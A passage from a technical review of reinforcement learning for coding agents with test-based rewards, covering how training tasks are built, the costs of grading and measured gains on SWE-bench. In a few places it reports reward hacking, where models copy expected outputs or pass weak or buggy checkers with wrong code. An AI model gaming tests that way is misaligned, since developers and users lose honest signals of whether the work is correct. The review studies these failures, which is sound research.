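Some easily checked tasks have also advanced slowly because developers paid them little attention. Epoch AI suggests this is why WeirdML V2, the automatically scored coding test, showed no acceleration. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, gives an everyday example: models that are excellent at code can be "stupid" about whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash, even though the one-word answer is trivial to mark. A summary of a later interview with Karpathy, reposted by MarketNews, adds "training attention" as a second factor. This makes the theory more plausible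 but less predictive, since whenever models do badly on a task, one can always say afterwards that developers neglected it.

AI also improved quickly at some tasks that are hard to check. Chat assistants learned to hold conversations, summarise documents and write fluent essays before verifiable rewards became common. They learned this from pretraining, imitation and human preferences. Karpathy allows for this in his original post, where he says that abilities without a check must come from generalisation or from "weaker means like imitation". Verifiability is therefore a better guide to what reinforcement learning can improve than to what AI can learn at all.

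Wei's main evidence also has a selection problem. He observes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade are easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of them. He adds that a benchmark that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few measurements of hard-to-check work and does not show how much more slowly that work has advanced.

### The idealised case

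*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) makes the most optimistic case for rewards from running code: they have no noise, are available at unlimited scale, give a dense signal, and leave no flawed reward model for the policy to exploit. It also concedes that a model can copy expected outputs into its program or pass weak tests with faulty code. Other work from 2026 qualifies each of the claimed advantages.

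Some test results are noisy because the tests depend on timing or a network connection. Prime Intellect, which sells computing for AI training, checked the public task collection R2E-Gym by running its reference fixes through the tests and retrying failures up to ten times. It dropped 56 of 4,578 tasks, mostly because of such tests (*Scaling Agentic RL*, July 2026), so this kind of noise can be rare in a well-prepared collection.

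The signal is often sparse. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) covers diffusion code models, which refine a whole program over several passes instead of writing it token by token. On hard problems, most of these models' rollouts earned almost no reward from tests. The researchers then replaced the tests with static checking, which analyses code without running it. One model's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 67.1% on HumanEval, but only from 14.9% to 15.5% on the harder LiveCodeBench. This suggests that a cruder reward can work better when a model seldom passes the tests, though the finding may not apply to the more common token-by-token models. Masud and colleagues still regard execution as the most faithful reward for code generation wherever tests are available, and recommend other rewards only for secondary goals.

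Automatic checks can be fooled, in code as elsewhere. In the controlled experiments in *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, tool calls and code let wrong answers through, and optimisation found those answers. The supply of tasks is also limited, because a person or a program has to create each task before a computer can repeat it as often as developers like.

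### Where the tasks come from

The `kernS` task came from SymPy's own history. Collections such as SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench contain similar tasks, mined from issues and their fixes. A task typically starts from a pull request, a proposed change, that a project's developers have reviewed and accepted. Software restores the code as it was before the change, installs what it needs to run, and runs the pull request's tests on the code before and after the change. A suitable task needs at least one fail-to-pass test.

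Much of the difficulty is in getting old code to run and finding tests that detect the right problem. Shi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks*, looked for changes that had broken something and were later repaired. One came from Checkmk, a program for monitoring computer systems. A programmer tidying the code had replaced the value `None` with an empty list, which made Checkmk report some network connections as down. Five candidate tests passed on the repaired version, but only one of them detected the bug by failing on the broken version. Of 522 candidate tasks from 11 Python projects, 172 proved usable, even though people had already screened the candidates by hand. The tasks were for an evaluation with strict requirements, so a training collection might keep more.

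SWE-smith creates new bugs instead of searching for old ones. It changes working code and keeps the changes that make existing tests fail. For `kernS`, it could delete the line that gives `kern` a value and use the existing test to grade the repair. So one working installation of a project can supply many tasks. The method still needs a project with good tests, and the inserted bugs may differ from those programmers make.

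R2E-Gym starts from commits, the individual changes saved in a project's history. A model writes the issue description, and the system can generate tests where the developers wrote none. R2E-Gym can therefore use a repair to `kernS` even if nobody reported the bug.

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) creates training tasks from the current source code alone. The system removes a working feature and asks the agent to rebuild it. The original code serves as the gold patch and provides the expected results for new tests. For SymPy, the system could delete the working parts of `kernS`, describe what the function should do, and record what the original returns for various formulas.

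| Collection | Starting material | Source of the tests | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench V2 | Pull requests | The pull requests | 20 | 32,079 |
| SWE-smith | Working code with tests | The project's existing tests | 8 | 88,130 |
| R2E-Gym, curated subset | Commits | Existing or generated tests | 1 | 4,578 |
| CodeMidas | Source code | Generated from the original code's behaviour | 23 | 5,545 |

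In July 2026, Prime Intellect offered about 365,000 tasks from 23 public collections through a common interface. About 198,000 were software engineering tasks in more than 20 languages, and the rest involved searching for information or using the command line. SWE-smith contributed 83,519 of the software engineering tasks, or 42%, so tasks based on inserted bugs make up a large part of the public supply. The totals also include some benchmarks meant for evaluation, such as SWE-bench Verified.

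Only some of the available tasks are dependable. Prime Intellect checks that each task's tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference fix. Only 2,232 of 4,703 training tasks in Multi-SWE passed, and some of the rejected tasks would have rewarded an agent for changing nothing. The company kept 6,275 of 32,079 tasks from SWE-rebench V2, partly because the environments for entire programming languages did not work. It kept a much larger share of Scale-SWE, 17,202 of 20,181. These checks cannot detect tests that reject correct solutions that differ from the reference fix.

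### CodeMidas from source code to trained model

In CodeMidas, language-model agents do most of the construction. An agent looks for a feature that users or other programs can call and whose results they can observe. The agent removes its central code, adjusts what remains so that the project still makes sense, and describes the required behaviour. The solver may implement the feature in any way that meets the description.

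Next, an agent runs the original code on ordinary and unusual inputs and turns the results into tests. It reviews each test for requirements that are not in the description. For example, if the description requires a certain type of error but not a particular message, the test checks only the type. However, if the original code contains an unnoticed bug, the tests may require solvers to reproduce it.

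The system then deletes compiled files, cached copies and old tests that could reveal the answer. It runs the new tests in six fresh sandboxes, two with the feature missing and four with the original code restored. It keeps the task only if the tests fail in the first two sandboxes and pass in the other four.

Three further filters use agents' attempts at the tasks. In the first, an agent searches the sandbox for leaked solutions. In the second, an agent makes four attempts and a reviewing agent compares the test results with its own judgement of the code. In the third, a frontier model tries each task several times, and CodeMidas keeps only the tasks that it sometimes passes and sometimes fails. This removes many faulty tasks, as well as those likely to give GRPO nothing to compare. But the model being trained may find different tasks hard, so it may still pass or fail every attempt at a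 task that was kept.

The process left 5,545 tasks from 3,185 codebases. The original solutions add or delete a median of 142 lines in total, and about two-thirds involve more than one file. Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 on these tasks with GRPO and a pass/fail reward. The model improved on all five outside benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench v2.1, which tests command-line work, its score rose from 63.7% to 72.2%. On ProgramBench, which tests writing whole programs, the share of tasks where it passed at least 95% of the tests rose from 4.5% to 21.5%.

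The researchers also trained the model on smaller selections, and on about 8,000 tasks that had skipped the cleaning and filtering. The table gives results on DeepSWE, an issue-repair benchmark distinct from the training system of the same name, and on 200 CodeMidas tasks kept out of training:

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Held-out CodeMidas tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 35.0% |
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
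| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |
| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |

The first thousand tasks produced about two-thirds of the gain on both measures. The unfiltered collection did slightly worse than those thousand, though it was eight times as large. Filtering mattered less on SWE-bench Pro, where the full filtered collection beat the unfiltered one by only 0.59 percentage points.

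The benefit of going from 3,000 tasks to 5,545 is less certain. The learning curves cover 70 training steps, and the stated batch size is 32. If each step used 32 tasks, the model attempted at most 2,240 different tasks, fewer than either collection contained. Some of the difference could then be due to chance or to which tasks the model received.

Training also changed how the model worked. Late in training, it read or searched the code an average of 40.1 times before its first edit, up from 27.2 early on. It also ran a wider variety of checks after its last edit. In one rollout, it added a feature for ignoring hidden files, then created a file called `.secret.csv` and tested the feature on and off. When Ye and colleagues compared rollouts on the same task at the same stage of training, those in which the model wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often. The checks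 may not have caused the difference, since the model may be more likely to write them when its attempt is already going well.

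## What does a test-based reward cost compared with human or model judgement?

A test-based reward can look cheap or expensive depending on which costs one counts. Running the tests on one patch usually costs a few cents, but the task the tests belong to can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and so can the model's attempts at it.

There are four: building the task, generating rollouts, scoring them, and checking that the grader is sound. The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) draws a related line between what developers pay once, to get a task working, and what they pay again each time a model attempts it. The table sets out what a developer pays for with each kind of grader:

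| | Test suite | Human labels or expert review | Learned reward model | Language model with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building the task | Working sandbox, tests, reference fix | Instructions for reviewers | Labelled answers to train on | A rubric |
| Generating rollouts | Model and sandbox time | The same | The same | The same |
| Scoring a rollout | Sandbox time | A person's time | One pass through a model | One or more model calls |
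| Checking the grader | Trial runs, search for loopholes | Second opinions | Fresh labels as the policy changes | Comparison with people or stronger judges |

A coding agent needs a sandbox to run its commands even if a language model judges its work. Dropping the tests avoids the final grading run and the work of writing tests, but not the rest of the sandbox time.

### Building the tasks

For Epoch AI's newsletter in January 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that sell them training tasks. Several said a task costs $200 to $2,000. One founder called $20,000 rare but possible, with such prices limited to especially complex software engineering tasks. A researcher had seen contracts of $300,000 to $500,000, while a founder said contracts often reach seven figures per quarter. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. The sellers don't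 publish their prices, so these figures depend on what a few insiders remembered and chose to share.

Some environments serve many tasks, which spreads their cost. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the price of a website copy for an agent to practise on at about $20,000. That is $100 per task if 200 tasks share it. A coding environment often holds only one task, because each bug needs its own version of the code.

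Automatic construction costs much less. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) spent $891,000 turning public Python projects into 45,320 working environments, or $19.66 each. They then spent $576,000 on having a model attempt the tasks and on selecting those of suitable difficulty. About 9,000 remained, at a total cost of $163 per task kept. *ClawEnvKit* (2026) reports 1,040 environments for $80, or about 8 cents each, but a model wrote these from short descriptions, so there was no existing codebase to get running.

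DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub, according to Kourabi and Patel. At $163 each, that many tasks would cost $4 million. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, they would cost between $4.9 million and $49 million.

Human and model judges need no tests or reference fix, but somebody still has to write the assignment. Grading with a rubric also requires criteria, and Kourabi and Patel report that people still write most of them. Prices for single rubrics are not public.

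### Generating the rollouts

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much computation a developer spends on each task. They expected rollouts on frontier tasks to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. They priced these at $15 per million, which customers then paid for output from xAI's Grok 4, so one rollout costs $7.50. A group of 64 rollouts costs:

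500,000 × $15 × 64 / 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer uses the task in five research and production runs, the total is $2,400. With the 100,000-token rollouts typical of frontier tasks at the time, the same method gives a total of $480.

Three people who work at Mechanize argue that a developer should spend about as much on a training task as on the computation used to train a model on it, since a bad task wastes that computation. Mechanize builds and sells such tasks, so it would profit if developers took this advice.

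Around the same time, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 per task, based on 100 to 1,000 long rollouts at $0.10 to $1 each. Mechanize's 320 rollouts (64 × 5) fall within his range, so the disagreement is mainly about the price of a rollout. Someone pointed out in reply to Greenblatt that 500,000 tokens is not unusual for hard software tasks, which often take millions. He answered that developers also train on many smaller tasks, and that customer prices can easily be three times the cost of the computation. A third of Mechanize's figure is $800. Greenblatt accepted that the gap narrows considerably for the hardest tasks.

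The cost also depends on the group size, meaning the number of rollouts per task. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) gives 8 or 16 as the usual number, and 64 for difficult work such as writing code for graphics processors (GPUs). With 16 rollouts, Mechanize's method gives a cost of $120 per run and $600 over five runs, assuming each run uses the task only once.

Two projects give a check on the price of a rollout. The blog post *slime coding_agent_rl* (2026) estimates that a published training script for a small model, with about 3 billion active parameters, would use 6,400 rollouts and $5,000 to $10,000 of GPU time. That is $0.78 to $1.56 per rollout. Fu and colleagues had a larger model, GLM-4.7, attempt every task four times. Their $576,000 works out at about $2 to $3 per attempt, depending on whether it includes the attempts at a second task collection. Both figures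 are above most of Greenblatt's range and well below $7.50. At $1 to $3 per rollout, 320 rollouts cost $320 to $960, which is about the price of many of the tasks that developers buy.

Greenblatt also expected developers to spend only about a tenth as much on tasks as on RL computation, because they can buy more computing power faster than they can expand task building. The totals that Barber and Denain cite are closer to his view than to equal spending. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. This comparison is rough, because the figures come from different companies and OpenAI's covers much more than RL.

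### Scoring a rollout

The slime script allows ten minutes for the tests. The blog post's example sandbox, with four virtual processors and 8 GiB of memory, rents for about $0.33 an hour, so running the tests for the full ten minutes costs about 5.5 cents.

A language model can score a rollout for about the same price. *RubricEM* (2026), which trains research agents with a rubric, assumes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro costs $1 per million tokens read and $6 per million written. At those prices, a judge that writes 1,000 tokens costs 1.1 cents for a 5,000-token patch and 10.6 cents for a 100,000-token record of everything the agent did.

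People cost more. The blog post *The Economics of Alignment* quotes industry estimates of $0.30 to $0.67 for choosing the better of two answers. That is far too little to pay an engineer to review a patch, for which vendors publish no prices. The last row below therefore assumes ten minutes at $100 an hour:

| Grader | Cost per rollout | Cost for 6,400 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, reading only the patch | $0.011 | $70 |
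| Test suite, running for ten minutes | $0.055 | $353 |
| Language model, reading the full record | $0.106 | $678 |
| Paid labeller, one simple comparison | $0.30–$0.67 | $1,920–$4,288 |
| Engineer, ten-minute review | $16.67 | $106,667 |

Tests are much cheaper than expert review, but they have no clear price advantage over a model judge and are often slower. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), a small commercial model typically took 1.01 seconds to score a batch of answers. Tests are also quick on short programming exercises. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, replacing them with static checking cut a rollout only from 29.3 seconds to 26.5.

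A model judge quickly becomes more expensive if it makes several calls. RubricEM makes one call per question to write the rubric and one per rollout, so a batch of 32 questions with 256 rollouts takes 288 calls. One of several designs compared in *EvoLM* (2026) scores every rubric item separately. With eight rollouts and ten items, it needs 80 scoring calls per question instead of eight.

A self-hosted judge model requires extra hardware. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), training with ordinary GRPO took 8.8 hours on four GPUs, while a version in which a judge assessed every search round took 11.7 hours on five. Training time rose by a third and GPU-hours by two-thirds, from 35.2 to 58.5.

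In RLHF, developers usually pay people to label a sample of answers for training the reward model, rather than to score every rollout, so most of the expense comes before the RL run. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives about $500,000 over six weeks as an example of a smaller labelling contract. The labels work best when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training, so developers can't just keep reusing old ones. The book estimates that millions of dollars' worth of this data probably never contributes to a final model.

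A learned grader can also be very cheap if a language model supplies the labels. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader trained on 500 answers that GPT-4o labelled for about $2.43. During RL on science questions, the grader used 2.33 hours of judging time, compared with 24.98 hours for a larger model that wrote out its judgements. The model trained with the smaller grader also scored higher, 0.643 against 0.594.

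### Checking that the grader is sound

Running a task's tests on the reference fix and on an empty patch costs about two to five cents on Amazon's sandbox service, which *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 sandbox-hours per task, at $0.33 an hour. It rejected two tasks from SWE-bench Verified because the empty patch passed their tests.

It takes much more work to find faulty tests, which reject good solutions or accept bad ones. OpenAI needed software developers to screen SWE-bench for these faults, and later audits still found more. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to make a grader resistant to reward hacking. The cost of this work is mostly hidden in the price of the task, and is one reason a vendor's task can cost ten times as much as an automatically built one.

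Model judges need checking too, and the more reliable ones cost more. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges on records of agents operating a computer. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $100 to judge the whole collection once and was right on 69.7% of the hard cases, while the best judge costing under $3 was right on 57.0%. An RL run can need millions of such judgements. Developers can also add a second judge to catch unreliable scores, but they then have to pay for both. In *Judging the Judges*, discarding rollouts on which two judges disagreed raised the trained model's score on a medical benchmark from 33.9% to 34.2%.

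### When the test run stops being cheap

Suppose a rollout uses $1 of GPU time. The tests would cost as much if they ran for three hours in a $0.33-an-hour sandbox, or for 24 minutes if they needed a GPU that rents for $2.50 an hour. Most unit tests finish much sooner, but a test of a long simulation or a model-training program might not.

Tests become expensive sooner if the training hardware sits idle while they run. The slime script uses 64 GPUs, which cost $160 an hour at $2.50 each. If all of them sat idle for ten minutes at each of the 100 training steps, that would cost $2,667, compared with $353 for the sandboxes running the tests.

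Developers reduce the waiting by updating the model with finished rollouts while others are still running. Amazon's service does this, but the GPUs that update the model still spent 65–78% of each step waiting for data in three groups of production runs. Yan and colleagues traced which rollout ended each wait and what had delayed it. Running the tests accounted for 8–11% of step time with one test suite and 38% with two. They warn that removing the tests might not speed up training by the same amount, because other rollouts might then cause the delay.

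Much of the waiting during training is for the model to write its rollouts, and a human or model judge would have to wait for them too. In the runs by Chen and colleagues, the GPUs doing the updates were idle for 30–74% of the time, mainly for this reason. In one run, the system started more rollouts than it needed and discarded 60% of them to avoid waiting for the slowest. If the discarded rollouts had all run to the end, the system would have needed two and a half times as much compute for each rollout it used. In another run, a single rollout took just over two hours (7,500 seconds).

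The number of sandboxes also grows with the number of simultaneous rollouts. Amazon created 3.1 million of them for 122 training runs in two weeks. Each spent most of its time waiting for the model's next command, and in a separate sample the sandboxes used an average of only 10.5% of the processor time reserved for them. Even so, they cost just 1.7–4.0% as much as the GPUs. *VenusRL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that sandboxes made up more than 60% of non-GPU costs in another production system, which could still be a small share of the total. The slime estimate is higher, at $300 to $1,400 per run, partly because it uses retail prices.

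Capacity can be a bigger problem than price. When Chen and colleagues tried 960 simultaneous rollouts, they exceeded their account's limit with the sandbox provider, and some sandboxes took an hour to start. Special hardware is even scarcer. *Metal Sandbox* (2026) describes 16 agents writing graphics programs on four Apple computers. The agents' sessions averaged 45.1 minutes, including 21.0 minutes waiting for commands to start.

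### Cheap by which measure?

The claim that tests are cheap holds best for the price per score, and mainly in comparison with human judgement. If a rollout costs $1 to generate, replacing a 10.6-cent model judge with a 5.5-cent test run saves less than 5% of the combined cost of generation and grading. That saving is too small to determine which grader to use, because a slightly less accurate grader could easily waste more than that on computation.

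The price per task can be low only when tasks are built automatically. Fu and colleagues' $163 is below the range that vendors charge, but it depends on a large supply of public code with usable tests. For other work, the developer must also pay for the tests, and a rubric may well be cheaper to write.

The price of an improvement varies most. Li and colleagues' GRPO run took 188 H100-hours, or $470 at $2.50 an hour, and raised a small model's score on SWE-bench Verified by about 13 percentage points, at roughly $35 per point. This figure excludes the 3,472 existing tasks used in the run, which would have cost between $0.7 million and $6.9 million at vendors' prices.

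Fu and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train models on rollouts that passed the tests in their tasks. Compared with training on an older public collection, this raised the SWE-bench Verified score of a 32-billion-parameter model from 50.2% to 62.4%, and that of a 72-billion-parameter model from 63.4% to 66.0%. Dividing the project's $1.47 million cost by each gain gives about $120,000 per point for the smaller model and $565,000 for the larger one. Reusing the tasks to train more models lowers the cost per point. Training for longer raises it, because scores grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps.

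Tests are a cheap way to score a coding model, but it is unknown whether they are the cheapest way to improve one, because none of these projects compared them with human or model judges on the same coding tasks at equal total cost.

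## What does reinforcement learning add when the starting model is held fixed?

Researchers can measure what RL adds by testing a model before and after RL training, on the same problems and in the same harness. Both scores come from the same pretrained model, so better pretraining can't explain the difference. In 2026 experiments on repository tasks, the change ranged from a loss of half a percentage point to a gain of 22 points. Developers had already trained most of the starting models to follow instructions and use tools, so these experiments show what more RL adds to that earlier training.

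### Arctic-SWE

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, trained the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B on 3,606 tasks from R2E-Gym. They left the issue descriptions and tests unchanged and wrote no new tasks. The model's score rose from 47.4% to 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 25.0% to 38.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The Verified scores are averages over four attempts at each of 483 problems. They excluded the other 17, mostly because grading them required a network connection.

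The run used one machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Two updated the weights while the other six generated rollouts of up to 100 turns. Snowflake, whose researchers led the work, reports that the best version of the model came after 340 updates and 43,520 rollouts. That is 128 rollouts per update and about 12 per task. The update rule, CISPO, resembles GRPO but caps the probability ratio ρ instead of the whole update. The system also stopped using tasks that the model always solved or repeatedly failed.

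The 62.0% is slightly inflated because Liu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to choose which version of the model to report. However, the score stayed near 60% from update 200 to update 440, and the 13.3-point gain on SWE-bench Pro does not have this problem. Most of their comparisons use only one run per setting, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

### What kept the training from collapsing

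Liu and colleagues credit the result to a sound training system rather than a new algorithm. Before the full run, they checked whether the system could memorize 160 tasks, each of which the starting model had solved at least once in four attempts. A working system should eventually solve nearly all of them. They trained on the set repeatedly, using 32 tasks per update and five rollouts per task, so one pass through the set (an epoch) took five updates.

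Two published recipes failed this check, although both reached about 70%. Both improved steadily for the first few epochs, so the failures would not have appeared in a shorter run. The Prime-RL recipe collapsed by epoch 11, and the SkyRL recipe fell from 70% to 36% within two updates and then recovered.

The same weakness limits training on large collections of tasks. If a model masters a fraction g of its unsolved tasks each epoch and loses a fraction d of its mastered ones, the share it has mastered levels off at g/(g + d). With g at 9% and d at 1%, the limit is 90%, however long the model trains.

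The researchers then repaired the system in stages:

| Training recipe | Result on the 160 tasks |
|---|---|
| Prime-RL's published recipe | About 70%, then collapse by epoch 11 |
| Stricter conditions for earning a reward | 74.5%, then collapse from epoch 42 |
| The same, plus a check of the model's raw output | About 80%, no collapse |
| The same, plus corrections to the computing system | 93.0% over epochs 100–150, 95.8% over epochs 200–230 |

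When a model writes an invalid command, many harnesses return a hint and let it continue. If the rollout then succeeds, training reinforces the invalid command too. The stricter conditions instead ended the rollout with a reward of zero if the model wrote an invalid or duplicate command, or ran out of turns or tokens.

Some invalid commands still got through because the parser, which extracts commands from the model's text, silently repaired them. The new rule missed six of the 13 malformed outputs the researchers tried, so they also checked the raw text.

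The remaining faults came from generating rollouts and updating weights at the same time, which lets a rollout begin under one version of the model and end under another. Liu and colleagues made the generating and training GPUs store a sensitive part of the model's internal state at the same precision, which more than halved the difference between the probabilities they computed. After each weight update, they recomputed stored results that the old weights had produced. They also spread requests more evenly across the generating GPUs, one of which had been handling 186 while others had eight. Rollouts discarded as out of date fell from 27 per update to less than one, and the time per update fell from 22 minutes to 11.6. Even with these changes, training still collapsed without the check of the raw output.

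A longer run showed that forgetting can return. Liu and colleagues trained the 4B model and a 9B version on 7,500 tasks from three collections, chosen after an audit of the tests. The 4B model reached 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, then fell to 55.6% by update 450, while its training reward barely moved. The system retired tasks once the model had mastered them and counted them as solved from then on. When the researchers retested the 4B model on retired tasks, its average reward had dropped from 0.95 at update 350 to 0.85 at update 500. The 9B model stayed at 0.97. The researchers suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to retain so many solved tasks while learning harder ones.

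### FrogNano

Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) also trained Qwen3.5-4B in *FrogNano*, but focused on supplying training tasks. Their system at Microsoft Research uses another model to write new tasks for real repositories, then adjusts them until the model being trained succeeds in about half its attempts. One task involved software that finds the narrowest interval containing a given share of the data. The model never succeeded when the task description omitted how to treat the endpoints, and always succeeded when the description named the faulty class and an input that crashed it. The system kept a third description, under which the model succeeded half the time, that defined the required behaviour exactly without revealing where the fault was.

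Kim and colleagues trained the model in five rounds, with about 300 new tasks in each. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 39.4% to 49.1% after the first round, then to 53.1%, 56.7%, 59.1% and 61.5%. The training took 256,000 rollouts, nearly six times as many as Arctic-SWE used to reach about the same score.

The two projects' results differ on how much the new tasks mattered. With about 300 existing tasks of suitable difficulty, Kim and colleagues reached 48.0%, close to their first-round result. With 1,500 existing tasks, they reached 53.4%, well short of 61.5%. But Arctic-SWE reached 62.0% with existing tasks, so the weaker result may have come from the training recipe. The comparison isn't exact, because the existing tasks came from different collections.

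The two teams also had opposite experiences with penalising long rollouts. Kim and colleagues slightly reduced the reward for successful rollouts that were very long, which kept training steady. At Snowflake, length penalties improved early scores, but the score then fell from 60.0% to 20.3% within 100 updates.

The choice of harness had a larger effect than either training run. The untrained model solved only 8.3% of SWE-bench Verified in R2E-Gym's harness, where about 96% of its rollouts ran out of turns, but 37.2% in Leaf, a simpler harness that Kim and colleagues built. Because they trained the model in Leaf, they also tested it in mini-SWE-agent, which was not used in training. RL raised the score there from 43.8% to 56.4%, a gain of 12.6 points, compared with 22.1 in Leaf. Part of FrogNano's improvement therefore depends on the training harness. Some of the rest may come from finishing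 within the turn limit, since the share of rollouts that hit the limit in mini-SWE-agent fell from 31.6% to 9.8%.

### RL after imitation

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) used SFT to train two models to imitate about 12,600 successful rollouts from two stronger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, and then applied RL. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which had scored 6.2% in another harness, reached 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified after SFT and 61.4% after RL. A 4B model from the Qwen3 series reached 27.6% after SFT and 33.4% after RL. SFT accounts for nearly all of the larger model's improvement, though RL had fewer unsolved problems left to work on because it came second.

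Early in Song and colleagues' RL training, about 20% of rollouts ran out of turns or tokens before the model submitted a patch. In about a quarter of these, the model had fixed the bug but kept testing the fix. Giving unfinished rollouts no reward made training deteriorate and eventually collapse. Song and colleagues solved this by grading the code as it stood and giving half the normal reward if it passed. FrogNano uses the same rule, while Arctic-SWE gives such rollouts no reward. Evidently either rule can work, depending on the rest of the system.

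The choice of starting model can matter more than both stages of training. Song and colleagues' 4B model scored 33.4% after both stages, while the newer Qwen3.5-4B scored 47.4% before its training in Arctic-SWE, although the harnesses differed.

Imitation can also prepare a model for RL. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30B coding model and tested it on 270 SWE-bench Verified problems held out of training. RL alone raised the original model's score from 31.9% to 35.9%, a gain of 4.0 points. SFT alone raised the original model's score to 35.2%, and the same RL then added 7.8 points, bringing it to 43.0%. The SFT examples favoured rollouts that tried different places and different kinds of repair, which may have given RL more varied attempts to compare. In RL, the model was rewarded for correct patches and earned extra for writing tests that caught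 faulty ones.

### A stronger starting model

The models in these experiments were far from the best available. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, began with a much stronger one, an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion at a time. They trained it on software tasks written by experts at their company, Surge AI, using LoRA and no SFT. A rollout earned a reward only if it passed every hidden test. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals:

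| Coding test | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 86.9% | 92.1% | +5.2 | +3.3 to +7.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63.9% | 70.3% | +6.3 | +2.4 to +10.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, another harness | 65.8% | 67.4% | +1.6 | −2.2 to +5.4 |
| DeepSWE | 27.9% | 32.6% | +4.7 | −0.7 to +9.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 73.3% | 72.8% | −0.5 | −2.7 to +1.8 |

Only the first two gains are clearly larger than chance would explain. The result also depended on how long the model reasoned. On tasks from repositories that Mehta and Chen excluded from training, the gain was 8.6 points at the medium reasoning effort used in training but only 2.4 points at full effort, where the range again includes zero. The trained model scored 39.7% at medium effort and 37.8% at full effort, so it may have adapted to its training conditions.

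Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that its tasks work, but it published the failures along with the successes. It also reports a significant overall gain for Kimi K2.7 Code, a trillion-parameter model that Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained by RL alone on 1,700 tasks in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. DeepSWE scores are not always so hard to improve, since Ye and colleagues more than doubled MiMo-V2.5's.

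### The gains side by side

Competition problems allow another comparison because they need no repository and little tool use. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, trained small Qwen3 models on such problems and tested them on LiveCodeBench v6. Ordinary GRPO raised a 1.7B model from 16.1% to 19.3% and a 4B model from 34.1% to 35.6%. An improved version of GRPO raised the 1.7B model to 23.3%. The researchers also found that training on DeepCoder, a widely used problem set, greatly improved the older Qwen2.5 models but hardly helped Qwen3, for which most of those problems were already easy.

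| Experiment | Model size | Test | Before RL | After RL | Gain in points | What else may have affected the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-SWE, unaltered tasks | 4B | SWE-bench Verified | 47.4% | 62.0% | +14.6 | Choice of version based on this test |
| Arctic-SWE, selected tasks | 4B | SWE-bench Verified | 47.4% | 65.0% | +17.6 | The same, and improved task descriptions |
| Arctic-SWE, selected tasks | 9B | SWE-bench Verified | 56.2% | 65.7% | +9.5 | The same, and some different settings |
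| FrogNano, training harness | 4B | SWE-bench Verified | 39.4% | 61.5% | +22.1 | New tasks from another model |
| FrogNano, unfamiliar harness | 4B | SWE-bench Verified | 43.8% | 56.4% | +12.6 | New tasks from another model |
| SWE-Master | 4B | SWE-bench Verified | 27.6% | 33.4% | +5.8 | Earlier SFT on stronger models' work |
| SWE-Master | 32B | SWE-bench Verified | 57.8% | 61.4% | +3.6 | Earlier SFT on stronger models' work |
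| Mohsin and colleagues, no SFT | 30B | 270 Verified problems | 31.9% | 35.9% | +4.0 | Extra reward for good tests |
| Mohsin and colleagues, after SFT | 30B | 270 Verified problems | 35.2% | 43.0% | +7.8 | Extra reward for good tests, earlier SFT |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 120B | SWE-bench Pro V2 | 86.9% | 92.1% | +5.2 | Use of the training harness |
| Competition problems, GRPO | 1.7B | LiveCodeBench v6 | 16.1% | 19.3% | +3.2 | Short limit on answers |
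| Competition problems, GRPO | 4B | LiveCodeBench v6 | 34.1% | 35.6% | +1.5 | Short limit on answers |

The projects used different tests, recipes and amounts of training, so their gains can't be ranked. Within each project that trained two sizes, the smaller model gained more on the test shown, perhaps only because the larger model started with fewer easy problems left to solve. On SWE-bench Pro V2, Arctic-SWE's two models gained almost the same amount, 21.8 points for the 4B and 21.4 for the 9B.

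### New ability or greater reliability?

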